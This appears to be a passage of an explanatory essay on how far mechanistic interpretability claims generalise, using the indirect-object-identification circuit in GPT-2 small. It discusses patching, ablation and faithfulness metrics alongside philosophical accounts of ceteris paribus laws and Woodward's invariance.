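# Scope conditions and the domain of validity of mechanistic interpretability claims

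## Circuits, how they are tested, and the indirect object example

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by identifying the internal parts responsible and what each contributes. Researchers often report a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections that they propose carries out a given behaviour. They usually find circuits in language models by running the model on a narrow set of prompts, often a few fixed sentence frames (*templates*) with slots for names, places or numbers. But the model accepts any text, which raises the question of how much anyone can infer from a circuit found on one template about how the model works on other text. A claim's *scope conditions* are the conditions under which it holds.

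### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer reads text as a row of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. For each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to that vector. Two kinds of component do the adding. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions (a head "attends" to the positions it draws on most), while an *MLP block* is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update, leaving out some details, as

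$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ is the output of its MLP block. The final stream is therefore a sum: the vector for the original token plus everything that the heads and blocks have written since. This is why it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed. The model then converts the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a token with a higher logit gets a higher probability.

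### Patching and ablation

To find out whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers change its output in the middle of a run and watch the prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the main technique with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model continues with "Rome". Activation patching takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher saves every component's output.
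2. In the corrupted run, it processes a prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and the researcher saves those outputs too.
3. In the patched run, it processes one of the two prompts again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the value from the other run.

If the model's preference between "Rome" and "Paris" shifts, the component carries information about the landmark. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting one changes nothing, so the first test misses both. If the behaviour needs both heads, restoring only one changes nothing, so the second test misses both.

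The corrupted prompt also determines which components the experiment can detect. A component that registers that the sentence is in English, or that it is about a location, has much the same output on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so patching will not detect it. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that a patching result applies only to the prompt distributions used to produce it.

*Ablation* is the same operation with the aim of deleting a component's contribution, and it comes in three main forms. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This is crude because zero has no special meaning inside the network and later layers may depend on the component's usual average. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some set of inputs, the *reference distribution*. This removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation replaces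 the output with the component's output on one other input from the reference distribution. Its advantage over mean ablation is that the replacement is always a value the component can produce. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a component whose outputs all lie on a circle and average to the centre, which the component never produces.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, published what became probably the most studied circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John, the subject (S), appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object (IO), appears once. They generated their prompts from 15 templates,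 with names from a list of 100, common words for the places and objects, and the two names in either order in the first clause.

Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Throw out any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

The proposed circuit carries out these steps with 26 attention heads of seven types.

| Head type | Number | Job on an IOI prompt |
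|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction | 4 | Produce much the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token heads' output |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pick up that signal and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
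| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if someone ablates the Name Movers |

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the model's output with *path patching*, a version of patching in which a component's changed output reaches only one chosen destination. They also checked some heads individually. For example, when they fed name tokens directly through a Name Mover's weights, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

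The three-step description is less precise than it looks. The S-Inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about which name is the duplicate and one about where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated their effects by patching in outputs from prompts that reversed one signal or both. They found that the model's preference for Mary is roughly $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one. The mechanism therefore works mostly by avoiding a position in the sentence and less by avoiding a name. On the original templates both signals point to John, so "throw out the duplicate" is a fair summary of either.

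The Backup heads surprised Wang and colleagues. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three Name Movers, but the preference for Mary dropped by only 5%.

The usual measure of that preference is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure because the final stream is a sum, so the components' contributions to the difference roughly add up. It also cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally. But it doesn't detect the mechanisms that lead the model to produce a name in the first place.

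### Faithfulness

If the 26 heads really do the work, the model should still prefer Mary when they are the only heads left running normally. *Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit run this way, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on a chosen measure. For IOI it is a ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{mean logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{mean logit difference of the full model}}$$

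A score of 1 is ideal, and a score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) reran the test on 200 prompts. The full model averaged 3.484 and the circuit 3.119, for a faithfulness of 3.119 / 3.484 = 0.895. Wang and colleagues had originally found that the circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, for a faithfulness of 0.87.

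The 0.895 figure is a ratio of two averages, not the share of prompts on which the circuit works, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both averages are 2.5, and the circuit gets a perfect score without matching the model on either prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the IOI circuit prompt by prompt and found that the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but unfaithful on many individual prompts.

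A good faithfulness score doesn't show that the circuit is complete either. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative heads, and it was about as faithful as the full one. They therefore added a test of *completeness*, which compares the circuit's behavior with the model's after removing the same heads from both. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap in logit difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original value (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence).

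### What "this circuit performs IOI" leaves out

People often shorten all of this to the statement that the circuit performs IOI. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people speak of "the IOI circuit" as if there were exactly one to find. The paper uses "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance, and accepts that the subgraph found will vary with the method. The short statement depends on at least six choices.

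Two of them, the model and the templates, are fairly visible. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the heads acting directly on its output did not attend to the two names, so the explanation may not transfer even within one model family. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness varies even within the original set of templates. It was systematically higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence than when the indirect object's did.

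The reference distribution is much easier to overlook, and it probably matters most. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation over prompts with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi…", and averaged only within a template. An ablated head therefore loses its information about which name occurred twice but keeps the information that a name belongs in the gap, since that is true of every reference prompt. The circuit doesn't have to supply that information itself. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, add that corrupting the prompt by swapping the two names can make different heads look necessary than changing the template does.

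Ablation methods can disagree about which connections belong to a circuit even when the algorithm is known, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection in it carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the connection is excluded from the circuit, whereas zero ablation destroys it, so the connection is included. Knowing the program doesn't settle which result is right, because that depends on whether one decides to count working out positions as part of the task.

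Researchers also choose how to measure performance. On Wang and colleagues' prompts, GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but this is an easy test, and the model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on IOI, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, though it used different prompts and may have scored answers differently.

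Test results also depend on the size of the unit ablated. Wang and colleagues ablated whole attention heads and left the MLP blocks running throughout their main experiments. The heads can't do the task alone. When every MLP block after the first is ablated, the logit difference falls to −1.1 and John gets the higher logit. Ablating connections instead of heads raises the IOI circuit's median score well above 100%. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, which used a copying task and a different family of models, circuits looked up to 85 percentage points more accurate when the test kept every outgoing connection of the selected components than when it kept only the selected connections.

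Finally, researchers have to choose a threshold for what counts as part of the circuit. The eight Backup heads are those whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary.

None of this makes the IOI result wrong, and most of these settings are reasonable, but they are part of the result. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same method, so faithfulness scores from different papers often measure different things.

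### Claimed and tested domains

The *tested domain* of a claim is the range of inputs on which researchers have checked it, and the *claimed domain* is the range on which they say it holds. For the IOI circuit, the tested domain is fairly exact, consisting of sentences from 15 templates in two name orders, with common English first names. The claimed domain is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues present their circuit as an explanation of how GPT-2 small performs a natural-language task, and they describe its three steps without mentioning templates. Read literally, the steps apply to any sentence with one repeated name and one unrepeated name. They are more careful in the details. When they tried prompts that repeat Mary's name as well, which weakened the model's preference for her, they noted that their analysis did not cover the attention pattern on those prompts.

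*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap for circuit discovery in general. Researchers usually claim that a circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour, but their evidence is usually that a particular ablation changed the model's output on the evaluation prompts.

The tested domain also includes the model's internal state. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, that effect was measured with the upstream heads at their normal values, and it might be different if one of them changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this directly for one link in the IOI circuit. They held a Name Mover's output fixed, changed an S-Inhibition head upstream of it, and found that the Name Mover's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the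 median run. A replication on 24 new prompts in 8 templates gave a similar result. The effect therefore seems to hold when this upstream head changes, though Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

GPT-2 small can often pick the right name in prompts that don't follow the original templates, and Nainani and colleagues describe three possible explanations. The same heads could be doing the same jobs, the same heads could be behaving differently, or the model could be using other heads altogether. A faithfulness of 0.895 on the original templates is compatible with all three.

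## Reading a circuit claim as a law with exceptions

In short, the IOI result is that when a prompt mentions one name twice and another once, and stops where a name belongs, GPT-2 small completes it by suppressing the repeated name. This claim is stated without limits, but it has exceptions. The model ranks the wrong name above the right one on 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' own prompts.

Philosophers of science have long argued about sentences like this. "Birds can fly" and "higher demand raises the price" also have exceptions that nobody can list in full, yet people still use them to explain and predict. People usually protect such a sentence by adding *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal", which turns it into a *ceteris paribus law*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces the phrase in economics back to 1295. Philosophers began to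 discuss it seriously in the 1980s, when they asked whether psychology, biology and economics could have laws. None of the philosophers discussed here was writing about transformers, so every application of their arguments to GPT-2 small is an extrapolation. Only the measurements come from the interpretability papers.

### Two distinctions

Schurz (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws: Classification and Deconstruction*, distinguished two kinds of clause. With a *comparative* clause, a law holds that if X changes then Y changes, provided that every factor X doesn't influence stays constant. An *exclusive* clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses only if no other significant forces act on them, and holding those forces constant would not be enough.

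Exclusive clauses are either *definite*, specifying what they exclude, or *indefinite*, excluding whatever would interfere. Anyone can rewrite a law with a definite clause as a strict law by adding the exclusions to its "if" condition. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, call definite clauses "lazy" because the speaker could have written out the full condition but didn't.

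| Clause | Ordinary example | Circuit version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | More alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely | Reversing the S-Inhibition heads' position signal lowers the preference for Mary |
| Exclusive, definite | A heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, if no external stress acts on it | The model suppresses the repeated name, if the prompt comes from one of the 15 templates |
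| Exclusive, indefinite | Birds can fly | The model suppresses the repeated name, unless something interferes |

Patching suits comparative claims very well because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and overwrite one output, leaving everything that doesn't depend on that output exactly as it was. In most sciences, researchers need randomized groups to make other factors equal on average. Wang and colleagues' formula for the two S-Inhibition signals, $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, is a comparative law. Reversing only the position signal changes the predicted preference from 3.30 to −1.32, so the model should switch to John.

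But Schurz proved that a comparative law holds for all values of the other factors only if the causes don't interact. Attention heads do interact, since the Backup Name Movers take over when someone ablates the Name Movers. So even a comparative circuit claim needs an exclusive clause. And the original sentence describes what the model does on a class of prompts, not what happens when someone reverses a signal, so it isn't comparative.

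Whether an exclusive clause is definite can depend on vocabulary. Marc Lange, a philosopher who defends hedged laws, argued that nobody could finish listing the exceptions to the law that a heated bar expands, since someone might be hammering on its end or a rigid case might enclose it. Earman and colleagues reply that the list is endless only in everyday language. In the language of physics, the condition is that no external stresses act on the bar's boundary.

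A circuit claim might work the same way. A list of exceptions written in terms of the text could include prompts with nicknames, quotations, lists of names and much else. In terms of activations, the condition for the claim to hold might be as short as "the S-Inhibition heads carry the repeated name's position to the end of the prompt". However, nobody can tell whether a prompt meets that condition by reading it. And if the condition describes nearly the whole mechanism, the claim is reduced to the tautology that the model uses the mechanism whenever it uses it.

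### False or empty

In 1993, Lange stated the central problem as a dilemma, which he attributed to Carl Hempel. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, illustrate it with the law that the price of a product rises when demand rises and supply stays constant. Taken strictly, the law is false, because a natural disaster or mass irrationality can stop the price from rising. If we add "so long as nothing interferes", the law seems to mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

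To see the first horn for the circuit sentence, let $A(p)$ mean that prompt $p$ has one repeated and one unrepeated name and ends where a name belongs. Let $B(p)$ mean that the model picks the unrepeated name by suppressing the repeated one. The strict reading is

$$\text{for every prompt } p:\quad A(p) \rightarrow B(p)$$

and a single prompt with $A$ and without $B$ refutes it. Restricting the claim to the 15 templates doesn't help, because the 0.7% of failures come from those templates.

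On the second horn, the claim holds "unless something interferes", where interference is anything that stops the mechanism from working. No prompt could then count against the claim, because a researcher could dismiss each failure by calling the prompt ambiguous, unnatural, or not really an IOI prompt. Lange gives the example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and adds another exception after each failure, such as "except on this track". It soon becomes clear that this person never committed to anything.

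Lange thinks that scientists avoid this problem because they share an unstated understanding of what counts as interference, and that no rule can state everything needed to apply it. Earman and Roberts answer that a community could quietly change what counts as interference as new data come in, and that astrologers could defend their generalizations by appealing to unstated understanding in the same way. Lange's answer is probably weaker for circuits than for metal bars, because engineers have long agreed on what disturbs thermal expansion, whereas circuit researchers don't even agree on an ablation method.

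Earman and Roberts also deny that this was Hempel's problem. Hempel was asking how to apply a theory to a particular case. To predict orbits from Newton's laws, an astronomer has to assume that only the bodies' mutual gravity acts on them. That assumption is easy to state in Newton's terms, and the laws need no hedge. The equations that compute each layer of GPT-2 small from the one before are something like Newton's laws, and they hold for every input. The circuit sentence is a much looser generalization about what those equations produce, so it is closer to the law about prices.

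### Completers

Some answers accept that the hedge stands for a missing condition and try to define that condition without naming it. In Jerry Fodor's version, many different brain states can realize a psychological state such as thirst. A *completer* is a further condition that, together with one of these realizers, guarantees the behaviour, though neither does so alone. In the simplest version, the hedged law is true if every realizer has a completer. Fodor expected that psychology couldn't state these conditions, but saw no reason why a lower-level science such as neurology couldn't.

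Fodor thought this version too strict, because some realizers probably have no completer. So he allowed such realizers if they had completers for many other laws about the same state. Peter Mott pointed out that "thirsty people eat salt" then counts as a true hedged law, since thirst figures in many good laws and its realizers can qualify through completers for those. Earman and Roberts think a repair by Arnold Silverberg, which also requires completers for sufficiently many realizers of the law in question, avoids this problem, though "sufficiently many" is vague.

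Even the simple version counts too many claims about GPT-2 small as true. Suppose the realizer is the part of the prompt that contains the three names, and the completer is the rest of the text. For almost any arrangement of names, some surrounding text probably makes the suppression mechanism work. But some surrounding text probably also makes the model answer "John", for instance several earlier sentences that all end with the repeated name. "Ceteris paribus, GPT-2 small completes such prompts with the repeated name" would then also be true.

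Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) compared the hedge to a cheque. Whoever asserts a hedged law promises that each exception has an explanation, and that the explaining factor also explains something else. This rules out ad hoc excuses. But Earman and Roberts found that it doesn't rule out "ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A rubber ball's molecular structure explains why it doesn't conduct, and also explains some of its thermal properties, so the promise is kept. The conditions don't require that being spherical have anything to do with conducting electricity.

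Schurz proved more generally that the conditions amount to little more than the assumption that each outcome has a deterministic cause that can be identified independently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. That assumption may well be false in biology or economics, but it is nearly guaranteed to hold in a transformer, because the weights and the prompt fix the scores for the next token and a researcher can record every activation in between. Even the made-up law "ceteris paribus, GPT-2 small completes such prompts with whichever name comes first in the alphabet" therefore meets the conditions. Whenever the model picks the other name, the activations explain why, and they also explain the scores of thousands of other tokens.

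So full access to the network makes this test easier to pass and less informative. Tracing a failure to a particular component also doesn't support the original circuit claim, because a researcher with that access could trace the failures of a claim that was wrong from the start.

Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, has a better way to fill in the missing condition. On his account, a hedged causal claim is about a *target mechanism*, the mechanism the researchers have in mind, whatever it turns out to be. The hedge limits the claim to cases where that mechanism starts, nothing interferes with it and nothing undoes its effect. The researchers don't need to know which cases those are. When Henrietta Leavitt related the brightness of certain variable stars to their period, nobody knew why the stars varied. Strevens takes her hypothesis to be about whatever mechanism made the stars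 in her sample vary, so it doesn't cover a similar-looking star with a different mechanism.

For IOI, the 15 templates can play the role of Leavitt's sample. The claim then becomes that whatever mechanism GPT-2 small uses on those prompts works by suppressing the repeated name. This claim has content, and it has already needed a small correction, since the mechanism turned out to suppress a position more than a name. But Strevens's account also requires a fact about when two cases share a mechanism. It isn't obvious what that fact would be for a transformer, for instance if different heads carried out the same steps on another prompt.

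What the researchers meant to explain also matters. Strevens discusses the postwar hypothesis that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment, which failed when both rose in the 1970s. A mechanism with exactly the predicted effect does exist, but it requires people's expectations about inflation to stay constant. Strevens doesn't let that condition save the hypothesis, because economists had meant it to describe the actual postwar economies. In the same way, if Wang and colleagues meant to explain how GPT-2 small performs a natural-language task, then prompts that the model handles by another mechanism count against their claim. If they meant to explain only the mechanism at work on the templates, such prompts are irrelevant. The domain they claim fits the broader aim, although the domain they tested fits the narrower one.

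### Tendencies that other parts can mask

John Stuart Mill thought that laws had no exceptions if they were stated properly. Heavy bodies *tend* to fall, and even a balloon has that tendency, although the resistance of the air keeps it up. Nancy Cartwright developed this idea into an account of capacities that things carry from one situation to another. Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, gives it a simple form: "ceteris paribus, all As behave in this way" becomes "all As are disposed to behave in this way". The second version needs no hedge, because a disposition can be present without showing, as a glass is fragile before anyone hits it. This also solves a puzzle raised by Lipton in *All Else Being Equal* (1999), that many hedged laws seem to have no instances. For example, no planet moves in an exact ellipse, because the other planets pull on it.

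This reading suits attention heads. A Name Mover has the same weights on every input, and those weights favour copying whatever name the head attends to. The Negative Name Movers have the opposite effect, which partly masks the copying. The Backup Name Movers are an even clearer case because they contribute fully only after someone ablates the Name Movers. The circuit claim would become "GPT-2 small's S-Inhibition heads tend to steer the Name Movers away from a repeated name".

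Earman and Roberts object that a tendency may be present without being strong enough to matter, so mentioning it may not explain what happened. Hüttemann replies with the example of a carbon monoxide molecule, which vibrates and rotates. A physicist first describes each motion as if it occurred alone, then combines the two descriptions by a fixed rule to get the molecule's energy levels. Neither motion occurs alone, but the rule determines exactly what each contributes. Hüttemann doubts that such exact rules exist outside fundamental physics and thinks that rougher local rules would be enough.

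A transformer comes closer to having a rule of this kind than most objects outside physics, because each head's direct contribution is added to the residual stream. But later heads and MLP blocks react to the changed stream, and their reactions don't add up in any simple way. Running the whole network gives the exact combined effect, but then the full computation explains the result and the named tendency adds little.

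Another of Lipton's objections concerns when a disposition shows itself. If the answer is "when nothing interferes", the dilemma returns. Hüttemann answers that it shows itself when the system is completely on its own. This is clear enough for a hydrogen atom but much less clear for an attention head, which can't do anything without input from earlier layers. A researcher who ablates the rest of the model still has to pick replacement values, and the result depends on them. The dispositional reading therefore only moves the missing condition from the choice of prompts to the choice of replacement values.

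Hüttemann's account of testing applies better to circuit claims. One tests a hedged law by varying the disturbing factor and checking whether the behaviour approaches what the law describes. As a magnetic field weakens, a charged object in it comes closer to moving in a straight line at constant speed. This supports Newton's first law over a fictitious rival on which every body rotates unless forces prevent it. An interpretability researcher could likewise gradually turn down the Negative Name Movers and check whether the output approaches plain copying. The alphabetical law should fail such a test, since there is no reason to expect the model to choose names alphabetically as the S-Inhibition heads weaken.

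### What normally happens

In the third family of answers, the hedge means "normally". Schurz (2001), in *What is 'Normal'?*, calls statements of the form "if A, then normally B" *normic laws* and finds them throughout biology, psychology and the social sciences. In Schurz's view they imply that most As are Bs, so anyone can test them by counting.

Evolution gives a reason to expect a normic law to hold in most cases. Living things have mechanisms that keep them in working order and compensate for disturbances. These mechanisms sometimes fail, but they must work in the great majority of cases, or the organisms wouldn't have survived. Schurz extends the argument to products of cultural evolution, so "turning the ignition key normally turns on the engine" can also count as a normic law.

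*Statistical and Non-Statistical Normality* (2013) argues that any descriptive account of "normally" must imply "in a majority of cases," but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher of biology Ruth Millikan among those who disagree. Someone might disagree because of cases like Strevens's example, "Sperm fertilize eggs," which is true because of a natural mechanism even though hardly any sperm fertilize an egg.

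For GPT-2 small, the normic claim is that $P(B \mid A)$ is high, meaning that the model probably uses the suppression mechanism when given a prompt of the right kind. To expect this beyond the tested prompts, we need a counterpart to natural selection, and training is the obvious candidate. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average error in predicting the next token over a very large body of text, so it tends to keep what has worked.

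Training is a poor substitute for natural selection in one important respect, because it doesn't require any particular mechanism to work most of the time. An organism must function most of the time or it dies, which is why Schurz expects normal cases to be the majority. But a mechanism that helps on one relevant sentence in a thousand and does nothing on the others still lowers the average error, so it can survive training. We therefore can't infer from a mechanism's presence in the trained model that it usually operates when a name is repeated. It might be like sperm, most of which never fertilize an egg.

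Training also acts on outputs, so it does not favor either of two mechanisms that produce the right name equally well. At best, it supports the claim that the model normally *gets the name right*, and only for text like the training text. It did not specifically reward good performance on Wang and colleagues' templates. What is normal on those prompts depends on how the researchers generated them.

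Schurz's laws specify no frequency beyond "most", so a normic circuit claim should predict at least that the mechanism operates in more than half of cases. The natural population is the set of passages in ordinary text that satisfy $A$, and the claim predicts that the suppression mechanism is responsible for the right answer in most of them. None of the main IOI figures measures this, because accuracy counts right answers whatever produced them and faithfulness compares averages. To measure it, a researcher would have to set a standard for individual prompts, for instance that the circuit's logit difference lies within 20% of the model's, and count how many meet it. Miller and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt scores come closest, but they vary so much that the result would depend heavily on the tolerance.

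The answer would also depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the mechanism operates on 95% of simple prompts and 20% of complicated ones. If nine prompts in ten are simple, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%. If only one in ten is simple, the rate is 27.5%, and the normic claim is false even though the model has not changed. Under Strevens's sensible rule for wording such claims, the quantifier should match how often the unstated conditions hold when the stated ones do. This might be "almost always" for the templates and "sometimes" for ordinary text.

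In what Earman and Roberts call the strong sense, a hedged law must be at least roughly true in most of its intended applications, and the science must also have no way of producing violations systematically. Taken literally, this would rule out every circuit claim, because ablation is designed to produce violations. It seems fair to set ablations aside, since a circuit claim is about the model running normally. That doesn't exclude prompts, which anyone can write. If a known type of prompt reliably defeats the mechanism, then by this standard the claim should include the exception, however rare such prompts are in ordinary text.

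### Doing without hedged laws

Earman and colleagues reject the whole project, mainly because they think hedged laws can't be tested. If all Fs are Gs, ceteris paribus, and some object is an F, we can't infer that it is a G, or even how likely that is, because other things might not be equal. If we can check whether they are equal, we can write that condition into the law and drop the hedge; otherwise, any test of the law relies on an assumption we can't test.

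They suggest that a hedged sentence instead refers to a body of precise information. When an oncologist says that smoking causes cancer, ceteris paribus, that information includes the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers and laboratory results on the compounds in smoke. This describes well how specialists use "the circuit performs IOI", since they know that it stands for 26 heads, a set of templates, an ablation method and a faithfulness score. The drawback is that the information covers only what researchers have already measured, while most people who read a circuit claim want to know what the model will do on other prompts.

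James Woodward also argued in 2002 that the standard analyses fail. One of his counterexamples, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the law that all charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second squared. This is a true hedged law for any *n* on the accounts of Fodor and of Pietroski and Rey, because some other force can always explain the difference. Likewise, "ceteris paribus, this head adds *n* to Mary's logit" is true for any *n* if the network's other components may explain the discrepancy.

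Hüttemann replies that varying the disturbing factors leaves only one acceptable value. With no external fields, a charged particle doesn't accelerate, so *n* is zero. For an attention head, the procedure would also give one value, but only after the researcher chose what to replace the other components with, and a different choice could give a different *n*. Woodward himself proposes dropping the hedge and asking over what range of changes a generalization continues to hold.

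## Mechanisms that hold over a limited range of conditions

According to Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if its causes had changed. A generalization with exceptions can therefore explain an event even if no exceptionless law underlies it. Most accounts of hedged laws require such a law because they assume that explaining an event means deriving it from a law.

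Suppose someone heats a gas in a rigid container and its pressure rises. The ideal gas law explains the rise:

$$PV = nRT$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. The law also gives the pressure the gas would have had at another temperature or volume. It breaks down at very high pressures, where forces between the molecules become important, but Woodward doesn't think this makes the explanation any worse at ordinary pressures.

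### Interventions

A correlation isn't enough for an explanation of this kind. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but only because both depend on the air pressure. To check whether the barometer causes the storm, someone could choose readings at random and nail the dial in place at each one. Storms would then stop following the readings. Woodward calls a change of this kind an *intervention*. An intervention on $X$, made to test a claim about its effect on $Y$, has to meet four conditions:

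1. It changes $X$, and the change in $X$ is entirely due to it.
2. According to the claim, this change in $X$ should change $Y$.
3. It affects $Y$ only through $X$. A drug trial fails here if patients recover because they know they got the drug and feel hopeful.
4. It has no correlation with other causes of $Y$. A drug trial fails here if the healthier patients get the drug.

A generalization is *invariant* if it still holds under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. Its *domain of invariance* is the range of changes over which it holds.

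An attention head's output and the model's answer both depend on the prompt, so a correlation between them across prompts is like the one between the barometer and the storm. Patching serves the same purpose as the nail. It overwrites the head's output without changing the prompt or any earlier layer, so it meets the four conditions about as well as any experiment can, provided that $X$ is the head's whole output. If $X$ is only one signal within that output, the third condition is harder to meet, because a value taken from another prompt may also carry other information. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by reversing the S-Inhibition heads' two signals separately.

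The formula they arrived at, $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, has the same form as one of Woodward's own examples, an equation for the height of a plant:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

$X_1$ is the amount of water, $X_2$ the amount of fertilizer and $U$ the effect of everything left out. For Woodward, this equation describes a causal relationship only if one can change the amount of water, at least within some range, without changing $a_1$, $a_2$ or the linear form. Likewise, in IOI, reversing the position signal should lower the preference for Mary by the same amount whichever name the token signal indicates. The formula covers only four combinations of signals and may not hold for others, such as a signal of triple strength.

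Whether a relationship holds can also depend on how someone changes the variable. A spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension, but not if someone stretches it in a way that deforms it. Woodward contrasts this rule with Maxwell's equations, which hold within their domain regardless of how their variables get their values. Circuit claims are probably more like the spring rule, since a claim could hold under resample ablation but fail under zero ablation.

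### Changes in the background

Woodward distinguishes interventions from changes in *background conditions*, which are conditions that the generalization doesn't mention.

| Change | Gas in a container | IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on a variable in the claim | Heat the gas | Overwrite the S-Inhibition heads' output |
| Change in the background | Paint the container | Replace "store" with "park", or put a paragraph before the sentence |

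A generalization can hold across many background changes without being explanatory. Woodward's example is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes". This would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else or China had had another leader, but a penny put in the pocket would not have become a dime. Similarly, high accuracy over 100,000 varied prompts doesn't show which heads are responsible. Patching can show that, but we don't know how far a result from only one prompt extends.

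*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) formalizes the distinction. It treats a small network as a chain, $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, $Y = f_3(H_2)$, where $X$ is an input drawn from an evaluation distribution, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are internal activations, and $Y$ is the output. Patching replaces an internal activation such as $H_2$. The network contains no other randomness, so the result depends only on which input and intervention the researcher picks.

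The separation is less clean in practice, because changing the input usually changes the internal variables too. Repeating Mary's name instead of John's changes the signals from the S-Inhibition heads along with much else in the network, so it mixes a background change with an intervention on those heads.

The size of an effect seems to depend heavily on background conditions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025) found that a component's causal effect, measured on one input at a time, varies so much that they call it "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". A claim that an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit difference may therefore have a very small domain of invariance. The weaker claim that the head raises the logit difference could hold much more widely.

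### Where to put the exceptions

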